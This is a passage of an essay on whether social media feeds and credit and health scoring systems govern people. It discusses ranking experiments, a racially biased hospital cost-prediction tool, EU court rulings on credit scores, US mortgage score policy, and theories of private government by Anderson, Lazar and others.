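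Brief exposure to recommendations may be too weak to change many minds. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with slanted or balanced YouTube recommendations about gun policy and the minimum wage, and found limited effects on polarization.

The six-month trial by Stray and colleagues avoids that problem, but its results are modest. Only three of ten planned outcomes showed statistically significant changes, and only two of the five rankings significantly reduced partisan hostility on their own. One favoured constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added posts from credible news organisations. Well-being, news knowledge and support for partisan violence did not measurably change, and users reported slightly worse experiences overall. Stray and colleagues point out that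 hostility between American partisans has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so a 1.5-point reduction would undo around two and a half years of growth. A reduction of that size would be useful across a country, though few individuals would notice it.

The same trial weakens, at least for X, the common commercial argument that making a feed less hostile reduces the time people spend on the platform. People spent 0.32 minutes a day more on X, but 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit.

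### Changing everyone's feed

These experiments leave out most of what happened at Facebook in 2018. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, publishers and politicians have no reason to change their posts, because they are still writing for everyone else. They do have a reason when a company changes the objective for all its users, because that changes which posts are rewarded.

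Stray and colleagues expect that producers would respond well if a platform adopted one of the better rankings, and that the benefits would grow. They may be right, but Facebook expected its 2018 change to encourage friendly conversation and got arguments instead. Producers could also learn what a classifier counts as "constructive" and fake it.

Even if producers don't respond to a change in the feed, its effects on individuals can differ from its effects on a debate. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models how a debate would develop under chronological feeds and finds that they consistently reduce the separation between opposing camps. The X experiment found no significant change in individuals' hostility. Both findings can hold, because people can hear from their opponents more often and still dislike them as much as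 before.

### Governing without persuading

Governing in Lazar's sense doesn't require changing what people believe. A tax, for example, applies equally to people who think it is unfair. So even if six months of a different feed barely changes anyone's opinions, it isn't necessarily an exaggeration to say that platforms govern.

Facebook's change affected people who disliked it. Peretti complained about divisive posts while his staff felt pressure to produce more of them. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack opponents so harshly, but ultimately "you use what works". In both cases the weights changed what people did without changing what they thought was right, as one would expect of a rule.

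The rule was fairly gentle. Facebook gave less reach to BuzzFeed's articles about animals and to political parties' polite posts, but it did not forbid the articles or fine the parties. Governments often work this way too. A maize subsidy forces no farmer to plant maize, but it can change what grows across a whole region, and it matters most to farmers who have no other way to make a living. A publisher that depended on Facebook for most of its readers was in a similar position to those farmers, whereas a user who saw a few more angry posts could scroll past them.

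The small effects on attitudes make objections to one company choosing X's weights less urgent. The experiments give no grounds for thinking that the weights can decide how millions of people vote, and party loyalty did not change even where some policy opinions did. The case for calling the weights a form of government is stronger for publishers and parties, whose reach and conduct changed, than for readers, whose opinions mostly did not.

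## What a score's target and threshold decide: health care and credit

Hospitals, banks and phone companies use scores to decide what a person can have, so a low score is harder to avoid than a post that a feed ranks too high, which a reader can scroll past. Researchers and courts have examined health and credit scores closely enough to show what the target and threshold do and which organisation chose each.

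### A health score that predicted spending

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most, assuming that these are the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, software of this type scores about 200 million people a year.

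Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They had the patients' medical records and the tool's inputs, target and scores, which outsiders rarely get. The tool predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year from a year of insurance claims data, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past spending. It did not use race.

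The health system in the study applied two thresholds to the score. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who looked at further information and considered whether to enrol them.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

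Yet the tool predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The difference in health arose because Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts spending accurately will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White one.

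To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap in health, swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure measures the disparity better than it forecasts what a repaired tool would do. The simulation relied on illnesses recorded in the year the tool was meant to predict, which no hospital can know in advance. It also never swapped in a sicker White patient. When the researchers trained a new model to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of its highest-risk group.

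### An error of fact and a choice of policy

The software predicted what its maker had built it to predict. The mistake was to assume that predicted spending was an equally good guide to the needs of Black and White patients. Medical records could have shown that this assumption was false before anyone used the tool.

The mistake was also easy to make, because the programmes partly aim to reduce costs, sicker patients usually cost more, and insurers already have good data on spending. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs.

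Correcting the assumption still leaves open what to predict instead. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that differed only in what they predicted, and looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
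| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what it was trained to find. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent expensive emergencies has reason to predict avoidable costs, while one that wants to help the sickest patients has reason to predict chronic conditions. Collecting more data would not settle which aim a hospital should have, so this part of the decision is policy.

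Total cost is hard to defend as a target, even for a hospital that cares only about money. These programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital can save little on a patient whose costs are high but unavoidable.

The health system's threshold was also a policy choice. A cutoff at the 97th percentile meant that about three patients in a hundred qualified automatically, whatever the model predicted. Which patients qualified depended in large part on the target the tool's maker chose. A hospital administrator could have doubled the number of places without noticing that the tool was ranking people by the wrong measure.

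### What changed after 2019

The researchers took their results to the software's maker, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. At the same risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The maker and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the rest of the model the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, and they began working together on a better version.

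In the trial, the tool's maker and a group of academics still had to decide how much health and cost should each count in the combined target. They may well have decided sensibly, but neither the patients nor the hospitals that used the tool had chosen them to make that decision.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 framework for using AI in hospitals, notes that the original study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. The maker's national replication largely resolves that concern for this algorithm, but other tools may behave differently, and there are many to check. One health insurer or other payer quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* described using algorithms in almost every part of its business, from care programmes to marketing.

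Researchers now look at targets more carefully. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) tells evaluators to ask whether the target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. It also describes a stroke model whose misleading inputs included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury, which have little to do with strokes but are common in the records of people who use a lot of health care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the care-management problem to study how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model identifies.

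Routine checking has made less progress. According to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024), researchers had not agreed on a quantitative method for testing whether models already in use would make health disparities worse. A hospital that buys a score may know to ask about its target but have no standard way to test whether the score would worsen disparities.

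### Who decides what in a credit score

Credit scoring divides the work among more parties. A scoring firm collects records of people's debts and payments, chooses a target such as a seriously late payment, and builds a model to predict it. A lender buys the score and decides what score is too low for a loan, or how much more to charge people with worse scores. Legislators and regulators limit what both can do. German law, for instance, requires a scoring firm to use a scientifically recognised statistical method and data that are demonstrably relevant, and forbids scores that rely only on a person's address.

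Unlike the hospital's percentile, a lender's cutoff is usually a fixed number. If the scoring firm changes its model in a way that lowers everyone's scores, more people will fall below the cutoff even though the lender hasn't changed it. So the firm can affect how many people get loans as well as who gets them.

When something goes wrong, each party can blame another. In two cases from Germany and Austria, the European Union's highest court had to decide how far a scoring firm can do that.

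### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells predictions of whether people will meet their payment commitments. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

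That last point mattered because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If SCHUFA only supplied information and the bank decided, the restriction would not apply to SCHUFA.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that division in *OQ v Land Hessen*. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. It relied on the referring German court's finding that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the applicant's score is too low.

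The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had scored OQ. The bank might have to explain the score, but it generally wouldn't have the information to do so.

Under the ruling, a firm in SCHUFA's position may produce such a score only if the score is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include the right to have a human step in and to contest the decision.

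MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that whether a score has enough effect to count as an automated decision depends mainly on what lenders do with it. Oddly, SCHUFA could therefore send the same number to two banks and make an automated decision about the first bank's customer but not the second's, because only the first bank relies heavily on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German legal blog, also considered a score less clearly a decision than a refusal of credit.

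The result is less strange when we ask who has power over the applicant. A prediction affects her only if someone uses it, and a bank that treats it as final can deny her a loan because of it. Under the judgment, the bank's refusal could also be an automated decision, so holding the scoring firm responsible does not excuse the lender.

### What the scoring firm has to explain

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit firm, found that she could not afford it. The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

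The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain, and a federal court agreed in 2019 that its explanation was inadequate. But Vienna's city council, which was supposed to enforce that ruling, decided that the firm had already said enough. When CK challenged the council, a court-appointed expert concluded that she needed the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule around the same time.

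The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. For example, a firm might say that CK would have scored higher with a different address.

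The firm cannot refuse access just because the information is a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

This would help CK find out whether the firm had used wrong data or had described its method falsely. It would help less if she thought the policy was unreasonable. Dun & Bradstreet can explain how it reached her score, but the phone operator decides what score a €10 contract requires. The right to an explanation doesn't oblige either company to justify its choice, or to ask customers before making it.

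### Which scores American mortgage bodies accept

In the American mortgage market, a public body helps choose the credit score. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and set conditions on the loans they buy, including which credit scores they accept. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), approves the scoring models.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had relied on one model, Classic FICO, for nearly 20 years when their regulator approved two newer ones in 2022, the ABA Banking Journal reported. These were FICO 10T, from the same company, and VantageScore 4.0, from a rival owned by the three main American credit bureaus. The original plan required lenders to submit both new scores with every loan, but the regulator later decided to let them choose.

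The change reached borrowers only in 2026. In April, the regulator announced new mortgage score models, the first in decades according to FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026). MBA Newslink's *Breaking Advocacy Update* reports that 21 lenders were in the first group allowed to use VantageScore. Liezel Once's *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* (2026) reports that on 4 September the agency's director, Bill Pulte, ordered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to accept VantageScore from every lender. That month, 37% of applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system included a VantageScore, according to Bolivar's *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore* (2026).

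FICO 10T will take longer. The regulator plans a pilot in December 2027 and broad use in September 2028. Lenders would then choose between the two newer models. *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026) gives 2028 as the tentative date for the changeover. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will accept both newer scores from January 2027.

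The choice of model can change what a borrower pays. A lending executive quoted in Once's *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (2026) described seeing perhaps thousands of people with a FICO score of about 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge fees that vary with the score, so the higher score can save a borrower thousands of dollars. But a loan originator in the same article says that people with long credit histories, herself included, can score lower on VantageScore than on Classic FICO.

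The borrower with two scores has only one financial history, so the higher score doesn't make her a safer customer. A 708 from VantageScore may not mean the same risk as a 708 from Classic FICO. Yet *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (Sinnock, 2026) reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have unified their pricing for the two models. If the same score now brings the same fee under either model, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have made it a policy to treat the two scales as equivalent, which neither scoring firm could have imposed alone.

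Pulte publicly defended the change by accusing FICO of being a monopoly and of raising the price of a score by 1,800% since 2020. A press release from HUD, the federal housing department, also quotes him saying that the new models would help people who reliably pay their rent to get mortgages. Whether rent should count towards a credit score depends partly on how well it predicts who repays, but someone also has to decide whether reaching more renters is worth the cost of changing the system. Here an official made that decision openly enough for others to object.

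### Is the lender free to ignore the score?

SCHUFA told OQ that its partners made the decisions, and that reply has some merit. A bank can weigh a score against an applicant's income, or lend to someone whose score is poor. If it decides to reject everyone below 600, it can't blame the scoring firm for the cutoff.

But the bank may struggle to use its freedom well, because without the weights its staff can't easily tell when a score is misleading. And if the bank considers only whether a score meets its cutoff, the scoring firm's model determines who falls on which side.

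Researchers can measure how much a lender relies on a score, but a high refusal rate among low scorers is weaker evidence of reliance than it seems. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores. Many of them may also have unstable incomes, and the bank might have refused them without seeing a score. The German court's finding about "almost all cases" has this weakness.

Comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff would be more informative, because they should be similar in other ways. If a bank approves 80% of applicants who score 600 and 10% of those who score 599, the score determines the outcome for most people near the cutoff. If the rates are 80% and 78%, the cutoff has little effect on approval. Records of exceptions would also help, especially if they showed why staff overrode the score and whether those borrowers repaid.

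The health study comes closer to such a test. Doctors could depart from the score when considering patients above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled in the programme were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the actual share. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have produced 26.9%.

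The people enrolled accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% for a random draw and 6.4% for the health-based choice. Doctors may have had good reasons that the data don't record, and eligibility rules also affected enrolment. Still, letting doctors override the score did little to correct its main fault.

Mortgage lenders have less freedom than those doctors. A lender that thinks a borrower's score is unfair can cover the extra fee itself, but it can't make Fannie Mae charge less. It also couldn't choose a different score until the regulator allowed one. An industry veteran in Once's *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (2026) expects switching to be slow even now.

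The switch does give researchers a good way to measure reliance. Many borrowers will have scores from two approved models, so researchers can compare outcomes for the same borrower and see whether approvals and prices follow whichever score the lender submits. The borrowers with a 642 and a 708 suggest that fees do. For approvals, the answer will depend on how often lenders turn down people who would have passed under the other model.

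## Private government and the power to set options

A mortgage borrower with a low credit score pays a higher fee, but nobody has ordered her to do anything. Facebook did not order BuzzFeed to publish divisive posts either. Most of us think of governments as bodies that issue orders, so the claim that a feed or a score is a way of governing needs an argument. The political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that companies govern their workers. Lazar goes further and argues that companies can govern people without giving orders.

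### What makes a government private

In *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*, two lectures given at Princeton in 2015, Anderson begins by defining government broadly, as existing wherever some people have the authority to give others orders, backed by sanctions, in at least one part of life. The state is only one example. In seventeenth-century England, church courts fined parishioners, and guilds jailed members for breaking their price rules.

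Here, something is "private" from you if it is none of your business, which can mean that you have no right to know about it, no claim to have your interests considered, or no say in it. A club's accounts are private from outsiders but not from its members. This sense of "private" differs from "in the private sector." A dictatorship can be a private government even though it runs a state, because the ruler treats affairs of state as nobody else's business.

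For Anderson, you live under private government when someone can order you around in some part of your life and punish you for disobeying, and in most cases treats the orders and the reasons for punishment as none of your business. Private government is a matter of degree, since laws and customs can limit a ruler's power.

She argues that most American employers meet both conditions. By default they can fire people for any reason or none, with a few exceptions such as discrimination and union activity. They can also cut pay or assign worse hours. Their power extends beyond working time. Penn State University threatened to charge staff $100 a month if they did not answer a health survey that asked about their sexual conduct and pregnancy plans.

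Many bosses never use most of this power, but Anderson thinks their workers are still unfree in what philosophers call the republican sense, because they depend on someone else's arbitrary and unaccountable will. A king's favourite may live in luxury and still be unfree, since the king could throw him in a dungeon at any time.

Economists argue that firms have bosses because no contract can list every task that might come up, so managers need open-ended authority to direct the work. Anderson accepts this as a reason for hierarchy, but it doesn't explain why an employer should have power over workers' sexual partners or what they post on Facebook after hours.

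### Why a right to quit is not enough

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that employers have any special authority over workers. They argued that a boss who fires a worker is like a customer who stops buying from a grocer, because either side can end the relationship.

Anderson replies that, by that reasoning, Mussolini was not a dictator, because Italians could emigrate. The freedom to leave may give a ruler a reason to behave better, but it does not remove the ruler's power over those who stay. Quitting is also harder on the worker than on the boss, who remains in charge. The worker usually gives up unemployment insurance and will probably end up under another boss with the same powers. Anderson compares this freedom to quit to telling people in the Communist bloc that they could move to any country behind the Iron Curtain.

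Anderson writes, "Consent to an option within a set cannot justify the option set itself." Her most useful example is coverture, the former legal doctrine under which a wife lost control of her property and wages to her husband. If the law had let either spouse divorce at will and let couples change any term by prenuptial agreement, a few women would have negotiated better marriages, but all women would still have had good reason to object to a default that gave husbands nearly all the power.

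Unlike the Mussolini comparison, this example works even if leaving is easy. It shifts the complaint from the individual contract to whoever decided what the choices would be. People make the same complaint about feeds and scores.

### Cowen's and Kolodny's replies

Anderson's lectures became the 2017 book *Private Government*, which also includes four commentaries and an introduction by Stephen Macedo that summarises them. Two of the commentaries mostly dispute her history of free-market thought. The other two, by the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Niko Kolodny, question the theory itself.

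Anderson calls American workplaces "communist dictatorships" because the firm owns everything and plans production from the top. Cowen suggests in Marginal Revolution's *My Tanner lecture comment on Elizabeth Anderson* (2015) that such language may be deliberate hyperbole. According to Macedo, Cowen also doubts that workers lose as much by quitting as Anderson thinks. He suspects that if workers grow attached to their colleagues and perks, the main result is lower pay rather than less freedom. He thinks large firms generally protect workers' dignity, partly to recruit good people, and that a firm that punishes someone for racist Facebook posts may be protecting that person's colleagues.

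Anderson answers that abuses such as wage theft, unpredictable schedules and sexual harassment are rampant at the bottom of the hierarchy, because workers get respect roughly in proportion to their market value. EPI's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’*, which has a preface by Anderson, examines this part of the dispute for a project that rejects the idea that workers and employers bargain as equals. If Cowen is right about the labour market, private government does less harm than Anderson fears, but her point about coverture would still stand because it doesn't depend on how many husbands are cruel.

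Kolodny shares some of Anderson's unease and tries to explain it. He doubts that the problem is being ruled by a person rather than by laws, because people make and apply laws too. He suggests the difference is that those who govern in a democracy answer to citizens as equals, whereas workers are subordinate to their boss. He gives three reasons why subordination at work might matter less than political subordination: people can leave a job more easily than a country, they consent more fully to where they work, and a democratic state ultimately controls the workplace.

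In reply, Anderson accepts that firms need hierarchy and that full workplace democracy may not be feasible, but she still wants workers to have some say, because control over important parts of one's life is a basic human need. Kolodny's point about state control is less reassuring if, as Anderson argues, the state gave employers their sweeping powers in the first place. Kolodny's argument is stronger for American mortgage scores, which a federal regulator openly approves, than for Facebook's points system, which the company drew up itself.

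Reviewing Anderson's *Private Government* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer found most of the commentators' criticisms fair but thought Anderson had shown that workplace power deserves philosophical debate. The reviewer also reports that Kolodny was not persuaded by Anderson's redefinition of "government". That doubt matters more when we apply the word to software.

### Governing without orders

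Some software fits Anderson's theory easily. A program that sets the pace for warehouse staff passes on their employer's orders. A platform's posting rules are orders too, and the platform can suspend users who break them.

A ranking weight is harder to describe as private government. Facebook rewarded posts that started arguments, and Anderson notes that employers also secure obedience mostly through rewards. But employers reward people for following orders, and Facebook had not ordered publishers to do anything. Rewards alone don't amount to government, since customers reward a baker by buying the bread they prefer but don't govern the baker.

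Lazar thinks that Anderson, like most political philosophers, focuses too much on commands and threats. He defines governing in terms of settling and enforcing an institution's norms, without mentioning orders. An institution, in his sense, is a set of roles, such as buyer and seller, whose norms determine what people in those roles can do and how they relate to each other.

Lazar distinguishes two kinds of power over people's dealings. Extrinsic power limits them from outside. A city can ban market stalls after dark or build a wall around the square, but buyers and sellers can still talk and haggle as they like within those limits. Intermediary power helps make up the dealings themselves. An online marketplace can decide which sellers a buyer sees, what messages they can exchange and whether they can haggle at all. Lazar compares extrinsic power to a river's banks and intermediary power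 to the bonds between the water's molecules.

Intermediaries between people existed long before platforms. A human matchmaker can adapt to each couple but can serve only a limited number. Law and language shape almost every relationship, but they change slowly and no individual controls them. Lazar argues that platforms combine the matchmaker's flexibility with the reach of law, so one executive can change how billions of people deal with one another.

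This makes it easier to govern by pre-emption, which means shaping what people can do instead of telling them what to do. One method is to leave an option out. In Meta's virtual world, a boundary around each avatar prevents other users from groping it, so the company doesn't have to forbid groping and punish offenders. Another method is to create options, as the law does when it creates marriage. A third, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls "hypernudging", is to make some choices easier and others harder for each user, and to keep adjusting as the system learns from that user's behaviour. A comment weight is closest to the third method, because it changes a post's reach without blocking it.

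Lazar would keep this power, because users can harass and deceive each other, and the company that connects them is often in the best position to stop it. Cowen similarly says that an employer's power over one worker can protect the others. Lazar asks who has the right to use such power.

### Pre-Emptopolis

To show that this question does not depend on orders, Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, where most residents spend most of their time in a virtual world. A single set of connected systems runs that world and makes disobedience impossible. If residents try to hit someone, nothing happens. They can't steal virtual property, and language models block any message that breaks the designers' norms.

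Many theories treat political authority as the right to make laws and force people to obey them, or as whatever gives citizens a duty to obey. These theories are incomplete because they don't cover Pre-Emptopolis, which needs no laws, threats or obedience. Its residents could still ask who gave the designers the right to decide what everyone can do and say, especially if the designers worked for a private company. Lazar concludes that authority is the right to govern by any means. People subject to rightful authority have a duty not to resist or interfere with it, and a duty to obey matters only where they could disobey.

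In one way Pre-Emptopolis is worse than a country with strict laws. A legislature has to publish a law if it wants people to follow it, and citizens can break the law openly to draw attention to its faults. Lazar calls publicity and the possibility of resistance "accidental virtues" of law, because they come from how law works and not from lawmakers' goodwill. The designers of Pre-Emptopolis could change its norms without telling anyone, and residents could protest only in ways the software allowed.

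I don't think a system raises a question of authority just because it makes disobedience impossible. A chess app that won't let you move a bishop sideways does this too, and nobody asks who authorised its designers.

Pre-Emptopolis seems troubling because it covers most of life and leaves residents nowhere else to go. The thought experiment shows that people can govern without giving orders, but not that everyone who removes an option needs political authority.

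Real platforms also have much less complete control. Lazar points out that old code is expensive to replace and no software is perfectly secure, so companies still rely heavily on rules and penalties.

### Are scores a form of governing?

Lazar's account of algorithmic intermediaries explicitly excludes tools that analyse people without carrying any communication between them. This leaves out many scoring systems, such as a risk score that a judge consults before deciding on bail, or a model that flags a child for a visit from a care worker.

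They could still help someone govern, because his definition of governing also covers extrinsic power. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set the scoring and fee terms for the mortgages they buy and can refuse loans that don't comply. Together those powers look like governing, even though the score only predicts who will repay.

Like a government, a small bank with its own score cutoff settles and applies norms for its borrowers. The bank differs from a government because it falls under Lazar's exception for people who decide matters within their own domain. He states that exception in a one-sentence footnote, but for scores the distinction depends mostly on it.

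### Power that a company might never use

In *Digital Domination*, the political theorist Ugur Aytac (2022) takes a republican approach, as Anderson does. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination, which says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if the people affected do not control the power behind it. A platform that has never removed a political post could therefore still dominate its users if it could start removing such posts tomorrow and they had no way to stop it.

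Pettit reserves the term "public domination" for the state. Aytac thinks it matters less who dominates a person than which of the person's roles is affected. A husband who controls his wife's housework dominates her within the family, but if he can also curb her political rights, he dominates her as a citizen. Platforms have a similar power over users because they control political speech, and Aytac calls this quasi-public domination. It is especially dangerous because citizens need to be able to protest and organise to protect themselves from other kinds of domination.

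Aytac argues that platforms can do this by removing political speech or by ranking it so that hostile exchanges crowd out reasoned ones. The first claim is easy to accept, but the evidence on the second is mixed. Ranking can show people angrier posts, but its measured effects on attitudes were mostly small. Companies may not have fully used this power, so those results don't disprove it, but they are a reason not to exaggerate it.

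Lazar has two reasons for not relying on this idea of freedom. He thinks eliminating every chance of arbitrary interference is neither possible nor desirable, and would rather reduce the risk of wrongful interference. He also thinks "domination" combines several complaints that we should keep apart: that people are at risk, that they are not treated as equals, and that they don't jointly control the terms they live under. An appeals panel, for example, might make wrongful deletions rarer without giving users any say over the rules. The first reason has less force against Aytac, whose definition allows for degrees of domination.

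### Injustice without a ruler

In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Renée Jørgensen (2023) thinks Lazar overstates the difference between law and code. Cities also pre-empt people, for instance by putting armrests on park benches so that nobody can lie down. Laws do too, sometimes just by leaving people out. American women could not get credit in their own names until 1974, and they had no rule to defy because they couldn't give themselves a line of credit.

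Jørgensen focuses on the kind of option at stake. Some options, such as being married or building credit, exist only because of social or legal practices, and whoever controls the practice can withhold them completely. General-purpose options such as speech are harder to block. When Chinese censors cracked down on protests in 2022, people held up blank sheets of paper in the streets and filled online posts with the words "good", "yes" and "correct".

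This distinction fits scores better than Lazar's account of intermediaries does. It also distinguishes between the kinds of control a platform has, since creators can often get around a ban on a word but can't put themselves in the recommended feed.

Jørgensen also proposes starting from the people affected by power and asking what options they need to avoid oppression. Injustice can then exist even if nobody governs without the right to. For example, two hundred landlords in a town might separately refuse anyone whom a previous landlord has ever taken to court. No single landlord would have much power over an applicant, but together they may leave her with nowhere to live.

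The drawback is that it can be hard to say who should fix this. Lazar observes that critics of social structures have long struggled with this problem, and that platforms are easier to hold responsible because a company can change its own system. If all two hundred landlords bought the same score, the firm that produced it would also be easier to hold responsible, since it could change the score.

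### Three test cases

Recommender and scoring systems include a video feed that most people in a country use, a small shop's online ranking of its own products, and a score that landlords use to screen tenants. Only Anderson uses the term "private government", so the table shows what each account would count as its nearest equivalent.

| Account | Dominant video feed | Small shop's ranking | Tenant-screening score |
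|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson: unaccountable orders backed by sanctions | Posting rules, but not ranking alone | No | Not usually |
| Lazar: governing without authority | Yes, including ranking | No, if the shop is deciding within its own domain | Depends on how landlords use it |
| Aytac: domination of citizens | Yes, where it controls political speech | No | No, though it may be private domination |
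| Jørgensen: unjust limits on people's options | Depends on what people lose and whether they can influence the rules | Very unlikely | Yes, if it shuts people out of housing unjustly |

Whether government requires orders affects which of the video company's decisions count as government. Anderson's theory covers suspending a creator without giving a reason, but not halving the creator's audience by changing a weight in the feed, although the creator may lose just as much income. Lazar's definition covers both.

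Any sensible theory of private government should exclude a shop that lists its most profitable kettles first. The shop gives customers no orders, controls no political speech and takes away nothing they need. Lazar's definition of governing might still include it, because the shop sets the terms on which it deals with customers, so he needs the exception for a person's own domain. That exception would be harder to claim if the shop became a marketplace on which thousands of other sellers depended.

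The accounts differ most on the tenant-screening score. Neither the scoring firm nor the landlord tells an applicant to do anything, so Anderson's theory normally doesn't cover it. The theory does apply if landlords can lower a tenant's score by reporting her for complaining about repairs, because the score then becomes a sanction that helps them keep tenants quiet. For Lazar, a score that a landlord reads and weighs is an analytic tool, but software that handles applications and rejects some before the landlord sees them is closer to an intermediary. On Jørgensen's approach, the first question is whether the applicant can still find a home, and her exclusion may be an injustice whether one firm's score or many landlords' separate decisions caused it.

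## Consent, exit and people who never signed up

It would be much easier to say who authorised a feed or a score if the people subject to it had agreed to it. Platforms can argue that their users did. To open an account, a user accepts terms of service that let the company decide how to rank posts, and anyone who later dislikes the ranking can close the account. Someone who knowingly accepts another party's decisions, and keeps accepting them while free to leave, has authorised that party to decide. So users have authorised the settings, much as the members of a chess club authorise its committee to schedule matches.

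If the premises are true, this is a strong argument. The company's right to decide would come from its users, so the company wouldn't have to show that it decides well. Stone and Mittelstadt say the argument is appealing because when people give up some freedom because they think it serves them, the power they grant extends their freedom instead of suppressing it. But the consent has to be informed, meaning people know enough to make a well-considered decision, and voluntary, meaning they have reasonable alternatives.

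### What people know when they agree

Many people don't know that a system is judging them, and Stone and Mittelstadt point out that people can't consent to something they are unaware of. A Facebook user at least knows that there is a feed, but a patient whose hospital ranks her by predicted spending may well not know about the ranking.

It is hard to say how much someone must understand about a social network's feed to consent to it. Stone and Mittelstadt think that being informed arguably includes knowing what data trained the model and what results to expect from it, and that some of the public will never understand enough. This standard seems too demanding. Patients consent to anaesthetics without knowing the pharmacology, because a doctor can tell them the risks. Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that whether an explanation is adequate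 depends on what the listener needs it for. Someone deciding whether to join a social network needs to know roughly what the feed favours and what it is likely to do to her, but not how much weight it gives to comments.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, according to DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*. But a company may not know what effects its own settings will have. When Facebook changed its recommender system's objective in January 2018, even an honest summary of the effects it expected would have misled readers.

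*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the consent notices that websites show before they collect data. Very few users pay close attention to these notices, and the constant requests make people less sensitive to them.

### Agreeing to rules that nobody has written yet

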